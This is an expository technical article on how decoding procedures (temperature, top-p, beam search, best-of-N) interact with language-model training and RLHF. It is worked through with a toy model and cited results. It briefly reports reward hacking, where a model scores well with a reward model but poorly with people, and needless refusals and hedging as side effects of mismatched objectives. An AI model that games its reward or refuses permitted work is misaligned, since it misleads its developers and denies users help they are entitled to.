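# Training language models and their decoding procedures together

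## How a decoder changes what a language model outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine these probabilities. To produce text, developers add a decoding procedure, or decoder, which is a rule for turning the probabilities into a response. Some decoders always take the most probable token, some draw tokens at random, and others generate several responses and keep one. The same weights can therefore give quite different answers under different decoders.

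A model's weights and its decoder usually come from separate processes. Developers train the weights at length, often with human feedback, but choose the decoder's settings once for an entire model or dataset. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) describes this use of fixed settings as a source of inefficiency. To bring the two processes together, some researchers train the weights for the decoder that users will get, some train the decoder, and a few train both.

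### From logits to a distribution over responses

At each step the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits s(v) into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u))

Generation appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x therefore follows from the chain rule of probability:

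p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution over responses the policy. A decoder that draws every token with its softmax probability produces each response with its probability under the policy. This is exact sampling, also called ancestral sampling.

A toy model shows what other decoders do. Suppose all its responses to some prompt have two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten possible continuations, one with probability 0.19 and nine with 0.09 each. After B there are two, y with 0.9 and z with 0.1. Only the response "B y" is correct. Its probability under the policy is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which makes it the most probable response even though B is the less probable first token. The next most probable response, A with its most probable continuation, has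 probability 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, defines a generator as a function that takes a prompt, a model and some settings and returns a probability distribution over outputs. This is the deployed distribution, from which users receive their text. According to *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026), it depends on the stopping rule and the length limit as well as on better-known settings such as the temperature.

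### The common decoders

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it always takes A and then the continuation with probability 0.19. The deployed distribution therefore puts all its mass on one wrong answer, and "B y" has probability 0.

Beam search keeps several partial responses at once. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the few results with the highest probability so far. With a beam of two, both A and B survive the first step, and after the second step "B y" wins with a probability of 0.36 against 0.114, so its deployed probability is 1. The toy model makes beam search look better than it is, because here the most probable response happens to be the right one. Welleck and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty sequence, and very wide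 beams made translations worse by favouring short ones.

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax. This is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches 0. At T = 0.5, the example's probabilities are squared and rescaled at each step, so B gets 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.308 and y, after B, gets 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988. The sequence B y then has probability 0.304, compared with 0.36 under exact sampling. At T = 2 its probability is 0.337, and no temperature raises it noticeably above 0.36.

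Truncation removes the less probable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, so the number kept varies with the context. A small change in a setting can take a response from impossible to more probable than it is under the policy. At p = 0.5, only A is kept as the first token, so "B y" has probability 0. At p = 0.7, both first tokens are kept but z is removed, and the probability of "B y" rises to 0.4.

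Best-of-N draws N whole responses, scores each with a program, and returns the one with the highest score. If the scoring is perfect, it fails only when all N responses are wrong, so best-of-4 returns "B y" with probability 1 − 0.64⁴ = 0.83. Another decoder generates the responses, and its settings affect the result. At temperature 0.5 this probability falls to 0.77, and at top-p 0.5 it is 0 for any N.

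*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) defines pass@k, a common measure of performance, as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. By the same arithmetic, this is 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ if a single sample succeeds with probability u. Best-of-N has to pick one of its N samples, so its success rate matches pass@N only if its scoring picks a correct sample whenever there is one.

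Decoder settings matter a good deal on real models, though not on every task. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, at five temperatures. Between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 56.7% to 32.9% on the programming problems of HumanEval. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, scores varied between 26% and 34% with no clear trend, and some of that variation is probably noise because the test had only 198 questions.

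### Sharpening tokens and sharpening responses

Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probability of each token and rescales at every step, which is different from squaring the probabilities of whole responses. Squaring the probability of each of the twelve responses in the example and rescaling once gives "B y" a probability of 0.1296 / 0.1704 = 0.76, whereas per-token temperature gave it 0.304. Squaring whole-response probabilities more than doubles the chance of a correct answer, while per-token temperature reduces it.

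The difference lies in the rescaling. Write α for 1/T. Per-token temperature gives a response the probability

p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of the powered probabilities at step t. As the short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, these sums depend on the tokens already chosen, whereas tempering whole responses divides all of them by one constant. After B the second sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. After A it is 0.19² + 9 × 0.09² = 0.109. Dividing by so small a number restores to the A branch most of what the squaring took away. A branch that scatters its probability over many mediocre continuations pays no price for it under per-token temperature.

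Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the size of the gap exactly. For two candidate tokens a and b, take the odds of a against b under response-level tempering and divide them by the odds under per-token temperature. The result is

exp((1 − α)(H(a) − H(b)))

where H(a) is the Rényi entropy of order α of everything that may follow a, a measure of how widely the continuations spread. In the example with α = 2 this factor is 0.109 / 0.82 = 0.133. Per-token temperature sets the odds of A against B at 2.25, and multiplying by 0.133 brings them down to 0.30, so B becomes the favourite.

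The correction takes a lot of computation because it depends on continuations that the model has not yet generated. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) treats response-level tempering as low-temperature sampling with such a correction added at each token. The two are the same at the last token, since no continuation follows it. Papagiannis and colleagues show that per-token temperature without the correction comes close to response-level tempering if the correction varies little among the candidate tokens, and matches it if the correction does not vary. In the toy model the correction varies widely, with 0.109 on one side and 0.82 on the other.

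*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested whether the distinction matters in practice. Its procedure, power sampling, aims to sample from the distribution p^α with α = 4. It generates a draft, picks a random position, regenerates the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that compares the two versions' probabilities. It repeats this as the response grows. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, exact sampling scored 49.6%, low-temperature sampling 69.0% and power sampling 74.8%. The same model scored 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. Changing only the decoder therefore closed most of the gap between exact sampling and the trained model. Most of that gain came from low temperature, and the last 5.8 points required nearly nine times as many generated tokens, by the paper's estimate.

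A probable response can still be wrong, and sharpening makes a model wrong more often where it is confident in a wrong answer. If the correct response were A followed by its most likely continuation, squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing would reduce its probability from 0.114 to 0.076. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain in true reward from sharpening depends on how reward and log-probability vary together across responses.

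### Decoding as optimisation

Ji and colleagues derive most of these token-level rules from one formula. Before choosing a token, a decoder chooses a distribution q over tokens. The possible choices form the probability simplex, the set of all ways of dividing a total probability of 1 among the vocabulary. Their decoder picks the q that maximises

Σᵥ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)

where the first term is the expected logit, Ω is a penalty on the shape of q, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The choice may also have to respect constraints on which tokens q can include.

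With λ = 0, the best q puts all the probability on the top token, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is the negative of the entropy, the solution is the softmax with temperature λ. Entropy, −Σᵥ q(v) log q(v), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. Temperature therefore sets how much spread counts relative to expected score. Top-k and top-p use the same penalty and add the constraint that tokens outside the chosen set get probability 0.

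The framework can also be used to design new decoders. Ji and colleagues add a term that rewards covering good alternatives at least once in K samples. At temperature 0.9, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 53.0% to between 70.8% and 71.6%, depending on the decoder's settings. This is a large gain at that temperature, but plain sampling at temperature 0.25 scored slightly higher, at 72.6%.

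This account treats one token at a time, so it ignores possible continuations, which was also the problem with "B y". Papagiannis and colleagues consider whole responses, maximising the chance of success subject to a minimum average entropy and a limit on how improbable the text may be under the model. The optimal rule again applies a temperature, here to the model's probability multiplied by exp(ηV), where η is a weight and V is a value computed backwards from the end of the response. V combines the eventual success of the continuations with their probability. In practice V is unknown, so designing a decoder requires estimating V or finding conditions under which it can be left out.

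The best decoder depends on the purpose, even when the model has learned the true probabilities perfectly. Trauger and Tewari (2025) analyze this case in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*. They find that sampling exactly from the model's distribution is optimal for reproducing the variety of the data. For finding the single best answer, only deterministic decoders can be optimal in general, and no decoder that runs in polynomial time succeeds for every distribution.

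### Rewards, penalties and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that responses earn a higher score. The score may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It may also come from a verifier, a program or model that evaluates a response, for instance by running code against tests. Best-of-N can use the same scorers, so a single reward model may be used to train the weights and later to select responses during decoding.

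Neither kind of scorer is reliable everywhere. Suppose the verifier in the example wrongly ranks A with its most likely continuation above "B y". Best-of-4 then returns the correct response with probability 0.54, but best-of-20 does so with probability 0.09, because twenty draws almost always include the response the verifier wrongly favours. Training can exploit a faulty reward in the same way. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimisation for cases in which a model learns too much from a given reward and gets worse outside the training distribution.

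The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference model is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where E denotes an average over prompts and responses, r is the reward and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The solution has a simple form: each response's reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. If "B y" earns a reward of 1 and everything else 0, its optimal probability is 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.25.

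Tomihari and Sato derive that if the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, the solution to this objective is response-level tempering with α = 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, this squares the response probabilities and renormalizes them, which gives "B y" the 0.76 found earlier. A decoder and a training run can therefore have the same target distribution, but the decoder needs extra computation at every query, while training does the extra computation in advance.

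To improve the objective, most methods use the policy gradient. It rests on an identity for the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights θ:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The training program samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting an average. PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms, refine this scheme. The identity holds when the responses come from the distribution whose logarithm appears on the right. If the program samples from one distribution and differentiates another, the estimate is biased unless something corrects for the difference. This is called sampler mismatch, and a truncated decoder can cause it.

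### The joint problem

With these pieces one can state the problem of training weights and decoder together. Let θ stand for the weights, φ for the decoder's settings, and D(π_θ, φ) for the deployed distribution that the decoder makes out of the policy. The aim is to choose θ and φ to maximise

E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from D(π_θ, φ)

The objective may also include a KL penalty or a penalty for computation. RLHF usually solves the special case in which the decoder D leaves the policy unchanged, as if users received exact samples from it.

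How much a change in the weights helps depends on D. Suppose training raises the probability of B in the example from 0.40 to 0.51 and affects nothing else.

| Decoder | Chance of "B y" with B at 0.40 | Chance of "B y" with B at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-4, perfect verifier | 0.83 | 0.91 |

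This update gains all the available reward with a greedy decoder but none with beam search. The greedy decoder's reward is also hard to optimize with gradient methods. Moving B from 0.40 to 0.49 would have left the greedy output unchanged, so the deployed reward is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, and gradient methods have no direction to follow where it is flat.

Work on the joint problem takes three approaches. In one of them, inference-aware training, the decoder is known and fixed, and developers train the model's weights to improve the decoder's final output. If the decoder picks the best of four responses (best-of-4), individual responses can often be wrong as long as one of the four is right.

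The reverse approach is to freeze the model's weights and train the decoder. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that selects a decoding strategy, such as greedy or top-p, for each prompt. In the toy model, switching from greedy decoding to a beam of two also changes only the decoder, and it raises success from 0 to 1.

Joint optimisation in the strict sense trains both the model's weights and the decoder's parameters for the same objective. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) does this for temperature, training it alongside token generation with the same task reward. Many papers use words such as "joint" or "end-to-end" more loosely, so it helps to check which parameters are trained.

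Training both the model and the decoder can also be redundant. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the weights and biases of the layer that computes the logits, so under exact sampling, a single learned temperature does nothing that changing the weights could not do. More generally, for any decoder that returns one response, some policy would produce the same deployed distribution under exact sampling, but a network of a given size may not be able to represent that policy, or training may not find it. A best-of-N decoder with a good verifier has a further advantage because it tests each answer to a new prompt after the model has written it, which provides information that the weights do not contain.

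## Why reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves the decoder out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs text from the model at four stages: people compare responses, the training program scores responses, developers evaluate the trained model, and users read its output. Each stage needs a decoder, and the settings often differ between stages, but the training objective contains only the policy.

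### Decoders in the pipeline

An early and influential example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good responses. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the reward model's loss is

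−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. In the last step OpenAI used PPO to train the language model for high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

The decoder first matters in collecting comparisons, because a reward model learns only from text that some decoder has produced. According to its report *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose between two responses from different model variants at varying temperatures, to make the pairs more diverse. It collected 1.4 million comparisons this way. It gathered new ones with each version of the model, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on samples from a distribution it has not seen. A new decoder also changes the distribution of samples, so a reward model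 trained on text from one decoder may misjudge text from another.

The next stage is generating rollouts, the responses that the training program scores. OpenAI sampled InstructGPT's rollouts at temperature 1. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version of its model. Before that, it drew K responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the responses it kept. Picking the best of K is a decoding procedure, but Meta used it to make training data, so the model learned to produce in one draw the kind of response that had previously taken K. This did not prepare the model for users who would themselves pick the best of several responses.

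Evaluation often uses yet another decoder. OpenAI ran its automatic benchmarks for InstructGPT at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding. Meta used temperature 0.1 and top-p 0.9 for the safety benchmarks of its pretrained models.

Finally, the publishers of open models recommend sampling settings, but anyone who runs the weights can choose others. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) follows the publishers' recommendations, which it lists as temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for the DeepSeek-R1 series, and 1.0 for both settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

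Many developers of recent models do not publish their training settings. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) surveys reports and recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers and no human preferences are needed. Of the 105 entries, 50 do not disclose how they sampled rollouts, including most technical reports on large models. Another 46 sample without truncation and at a temperature that the training update also applies. Seven sample from a different distribution than the one they differentiate, without correcting for the difference, and two truncate with a correction. The commonly cited settings for open models, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are evaluation settings, so they do not reveal how developers trained the models.

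Software defaults are similar to the disclosed settings. Of the 19 training programs that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 sample at temperature 1 without top-p truncation by default. A developer who doesn't configure the decoder will therefore usually get exact sampling.

### Where the gradient assumes exact sampling

Leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, the InstructGPT objective is

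J(θ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π_θ

The reference π_ref is the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and OpenAI set β to 0.02. To find the gradient for one prompt, write R(y) for everything inside the square brackets and turn the expectation into a sum:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇R(y)

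The second sum vanishes. The reward does not depend on the weights, so ∇R(y) is −β ∇log π_θ(y), and π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) is the same as ∇π_θ(y). The sum is therefore −β times the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Applying the same identity to the first sum gives

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The last step assumes exact sampling. A training program cannot sum over every possible response, so it averages over the responses it samples. This average estimates the sum only if the program draws each response with its probability under the policy.

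The usual practice of subtracting an average reward rests on the same assumption. Subtracting a constant c from every reward is harmless under exact sampling because the expected value of c ∇log π_θ(y) is then zero. If the tokens come from some other sampler μ, Wang and colleagues show that at each step this expected value is

−c ∇KL(μ, π_θ)

with μ held fixed. It is zero only when μ and the policy are the same. Otherwise, a constant added to the rewards pulls the policy towards the sampler or pushes it away, which can make training unstable.

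To put a decoder into the objective, replace π_θ(y) with the deployed probability D(π_θ, φ)(y). Leaving out the KL penalty, the same steps give

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log D(π_θ, φ)(y)], with y drawn from D(π_θ, φ)

The training program now has to generate responses with the decoder and differentiate the logarithm of their deployed probabilities. If it only generates the responses, it has a sampler mismatch. The formula differentiates through the decoder but not the reward, so only the reward can be a black box, such as a suite of software tests.

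The KL penalty also applies only to the policy. In the toy model from the previous section, where "B y" is the only correct response, training at β = 1 produces a policy with a KL divergence of 0.12 from the reference. Greedy decoding from this policy always returns "B y", so the deployed distribution has a divergence of 1.02. Because the decoder can move the output this much further from the reference without being penalized, the penalty is a weaker safeguard against a faulty reward.

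### Possible reasons for the omission

One technical explanation is that decoders have no useful gradient. This is correct for greedy decoding, as the previous section showed, and partly correct for truncation. In the toy model, top-p 0.7 removes z, so the deployed probability of "B y" equals the probability of B. Training can raise this probability by favouring B over A, but gets no signal about y and z. At top-p 0.5, the deployed probability of "B y" is 0 and training gets no signal.

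The explanation fails for other decoders. To account for a fixed temperature, the training program only has to divide its logits by that temperature, which 13 of the 19 programs in the survey by Wang and colleagues already do. With a perfect verifier, the success rate of best-of-4 is a smooth function of the chance that one sample is correct. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers decoders whose deployed distribution is differentiable with respect to the policy. It confirms that best-of-N meets this condition and proves that standard RLHF is suboptimal for such decoders.

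Another possible reason is that one set of weights serves many decoders. A developer who releases open weights cannot know whether users will sample at temperature 0.6 or 1.0, or whether they will take one response or a hundred. Training for one decoder could make the model worse under another. However, standard training already targets one decoder, exact sampling, and an update that helps under exact sampling may do nothing under another decoder, as happened with beam search in the toy model. The argument is also weaker where a company serves its own model and controls the settings. Even for open models, a developer could train for the settings it recommends or for an average over several likely decoders.

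Reinforcement learning from human feedback probably also leaves the decoder out because evaluation comes after training, often with different software, and a decoder setting is easy to change at that point. The full title of *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) calls the policy at inference "the real objective" of reinforcement learning, yet the paper's experiments train at temperature 1.0 and evaluate at 0.7. The paper deals with a different mismatch, in which the program that generates text and the program that trains the weights compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the resulting loss of performance the "deployment gap". It notes that corrections to the gradient don't close this gap, because the weights are still optimal for the wrong distribution. The same reasoning applies to a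 decoder, where the difference between the two distributions is deliberate.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the separation of training and evaluation "objective mismatch". Developers train a reward model to agree with recorded preferences, train a policy to score well on the reward model, and judge the result with benchmarks or human comparisons. They assume that success at each stage carries over to the next, but nothing guarantees it. The reward models cited in the paper agree with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time, so a policy can gain reward while becoming less useful. Lambert and Calandra mention needless refusals and excessive hedging as symptoms.

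Decoders play only a small part in this argument. Lambert and Calandra recommend research on sampling guided by a reward model's values, but most of their proposals concern reward models, preference data and evaluation. They also consider the link between policy training and evaluation the least important source of mismatch. Errors in the reward model and a mismatch between training and decoding can occur separately. Even with a perfect reward model, the policy would still be trained for exact samples when users get greedy outputs. Fixing that mismatch would not stop users from getting outputs that a bad reward model had scored highly.

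The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its environment will behave and a separate planner uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictions don't always lead to the best actions. The term also fits decoders rather well, because a language model's weights supply predictions and its decoder uses them to choose the output.

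### Whether low entropy makes the decoder irrelevant

Training usually concentrates probability on fewer responses. If it puts nearly all the probability on one good response, every reasonable decoder will return that response, and leaving the decoder out of training will make little difference. To show how much training concentrates probability in the toy model, the table gives the chance of "B y" before training and under the optimal policies at two strengths of the KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for "B y" and 0 for everything else.

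| Decoder | Before training | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.74 | above 0.99 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between decoders measure 0.36 before training, and they shrink to 0.19 with the weak KL penalty but grow to 0.53 with the stronger one. So training makes the decoder matter less only after it has moved the model far enough from the original, and the KL penalty is there to keep the model from moving too far.

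Measurements on real models mostly support the idea for tasks with one correct answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the model after reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable across temperatures. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a trained version of Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The probability of at least one correct answer in 256 samples was 58.25% at temperature 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. The largest difference is about four problems. Drawing 256 samples may hide larger effects on single responses, and all three runs used top-p 0.95, which removes improbable tokens that a high temperature would otherwise allow.

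Low entropy still does not determine which decoder is best. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a method that trains a model to be more confident. The model trained for confidence got steadily worse as the evaluation temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often improved.

Some of the insensitivity also results from leaving the decoder out. When training rewards exact samples, the policy can increase its reward by avoiding mediocre tokens, which a low temperature or truncation could have removed instead. This suits users who want one answer, but it can make drawing many samples less useful. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Polaris-4B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with its base model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The trained model did clearly better with few samples.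 With 128 samples per problem and a range of temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the base model caught up, and each model failed on three problems, two of which were the same. The trained model ran only at its suggested temperature of 1.4, so the base model had a wider range of decoders, but the result still suggests that a large gain for one response can disappear when the decoder draws many.

### Training moves the best temperature

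Meta found in 2023 that the best decoder setting changes during training. Its researchers took a model fine-tuned on demonstrations and one that had gone through RLHF, drew up to 100 responses per prompt from each at different temperatures, and recorded the highest reward-model score among the first N. The best temperature differed between the two models, and for the RLHF model it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when N was between 10 and 100. *Llama 2* concludes that developers with limited computation need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

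The experiment measured the highest score among many samples, which tends to increase with variety and includes any errors in the reward model. Developers can use the result to generate candidates for best-of-N, but it does not show that a user who reads a single response should choose 1.2.

In a further experiment, Meta researchers found that RLHF had taught the model something like a separate temperature for each type of prompt. They sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how much the responses overlap. On creative prompts, a higher temperature kept producing more varied text, much as it had before RLHF. On factual prompts, later versions tended to give the same answer even at high temperatures. No single decoder setting could reproduce this effect. If training had merely multiplied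 all the logits by 1.25, sampling at temperature 1.25 would restore the original policy exactly.

Newer work finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes a shift in the same direction. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning on AMC23, another set of competition problems. At temperature 0.6, the trained model's output had an entropy of 0.22, compared with about 0.47 for the base model. The trained model needed a temperature of 0.9 to reach 0.47.

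*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that programming models became more stable at high temperatures during training, and that the diversity of their output converged across temperature settings. Starting with a low temperature and switching to a high one worked better than using a high temperature throughout. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives seemingly contrary advice, because its early training was unstable at a temperature of 0.6 and steadier at 1.2.

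The two findings need not conflict, because the same temperature can leave one model almost deterministic and another incoherent. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) therefore recommends choosing a temperature that keeps the entropy after temperature scaling near 0.3. In its experiments, entropy started at about 0.15 when training at a temperature of 0.6, which led to too little exploration, and at about 0.4 when training at 1.0. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) adds that the ranking of temperatures can flip as training progresses, so a search at the start may pick the wrong one. It samples each prompt at several temperatures rather than relying on one.

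These studies choose a temperature that produces good training data. Developers choose the temperature for users separately, and a setting tuned on an early version of the model may be wrong for the final one. Retuning it after training takes little compute, which is a good practical reason to keep training and decoder tuning separate. But retuning cannot recover anything that the weights might have gained by adapting to the decoder.

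### Fitting a distribution or optimising the output

There is also a theoretical case for separation. As the previous section noted, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, π*, is the reference model's distribution multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and divided by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence that a response is a good one, and π* is the posterior. Substituting π* into the objective gives

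E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising the left side is the same as making π as close as possible to π*. We can therefore view RLHF as fitting π to a target distribution, and exact sampling as the natural way to draw from the fitted model.

On this reading, choosing which distribution the responses should follow is a separate problem from finding a way to sample from it. Training the weights is one solution to the second problem, and decoding is another. For example, a developer who wants inoffensive text can train a model to write it, or can leave the weights alone and discard offensive samples until an acceptable one appears. Developers could even use a slow decoder to test whether a target distribution is any good before training a model to match it.

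This view depends on the penalty, which keeps the policy's responses varied. Without it, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if thousands of others scored almost as well. A request for a poem would always produce the same poem. The choice of decoder would then make no difference, because temperature, truncation, beam search and best-of-N all return the same text when the policy can produce only one response.

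This also exposes a weakness in the case for separating training from decoding. The target π* describes samples drawn without adjusting the model's probabilities, so if a company serves the model at temperature 0.5, its users receive a different distribution from the one the reward and prior define. Separation makes sense if the company treats π* as an estimate of which responses are good and then chooses a decoder to act on it, but less sense if the company wants users to receive samples from π* itself.

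The opposing view is that developers should optimise what they want from the samples. For most questions a random answer has no advantage over the best one, so a policy without entropy would be fine. Where variety is useful, the objective can reward it directly. If users want ten drafts, training can reward a set of ten for being both good and varied. If a program retries a problem until it succeeds, training can reward an attempt for working where earlier attempts failed. Staying close to the pretrained model is an indirect way to get either result.

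The KL penalty would then be a practical way to keep the policy exploring and stop it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. The developers' explanations are closer to this than to Bayes' rule. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Meta found that it made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well with the reward model but poorly with people. Balashankar and colleagues argue that it preserves the fine-tuned model's abilities while training adds a new one.

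The disagreement depends largely on how far one trusts the reward. If the reward is reliable and the decoder is known, it is hard to justify optimising exact samples from the policy, since nobody will see them. Training harder for the final output also exploits the reward's errors more when the reward is unreliable, and staying close to the pretrained model then gives real protection. But that protection would have to cover the deployed distribution, and the standard penalty applies only to the policy's distribution before decoding.

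## Training sequence models for beam search

Between about 2015 and 2019, several groups trained models for the decoder they would be used with. The models were mostly recurrent networks that translated sentences or tagged each word in them. According to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), every neural translation system used beam search, so researchers knew which decoder to train for. Few people train language models this way today, but these groups ran into most of the difficulties that later methods face.

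The standard training method was cross-entropy, which raises the log-probability of each token in a human-written reference, given the reference tokens before it. Researchers usually scored translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

### When better search gave worse output

Beam search usually beat greedy decoding in translation, but only up to a certain width. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* puts the limit at about 5, while *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found the best widths between 30 and 50 in almost all cases. Beyond the limit, translations became shorter and worse.

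In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a model's most probable translation for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. This was feasible because the log-probability of a text can only fall as the text grows, so their program could abandon any partial translation that scored below the best complete one found so far. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 BLEU, beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3, and exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable output was an empty translation. Beam search did well partly because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

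An empty output can be more probable than a full translation because the probabilities of a translation's tokens are multiplied together. If each token of a 20-token translation has probability 0.8, the whole translation has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, which is lower than that of an empty translation with probability 0.02. At 40 tokens, the translation's probability falls to about 0.00013. In milder cases, the output is missing only a few words. In an example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the model scored a German sentence calling a man a former city councillor above a longer one that also gave his party. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that wider beams also return more untranslated copies of the source sentence, which made up 3.5% of outputs at a width of 20 compared with 2.6% for greedy decoding.

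Beam search could also hurt in tagging, where the output has one tag per word and so cannot be too short. In *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, Goyal, Neubig and colleagues (2017) trained a model to find names of people, places and organisations in German text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of predictions that are right, was 54.92 with greedy decoding and 51.34 with a beam of three. Most words in the training data have the tag "O", for "not a name", and beam search tended to choose sequences with too many "O" tags.

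### Exposure to the model's own errors

A common explanation for such failures is exposure bias, which *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes. During cross-entropy training, the model always predicts the next token after a correct prefix from the reference. In use, it continues a prefix that it generated itself. If that prefix contains a mistake, it is unlike the prefixes the model was trained on, and one error can lead to more.

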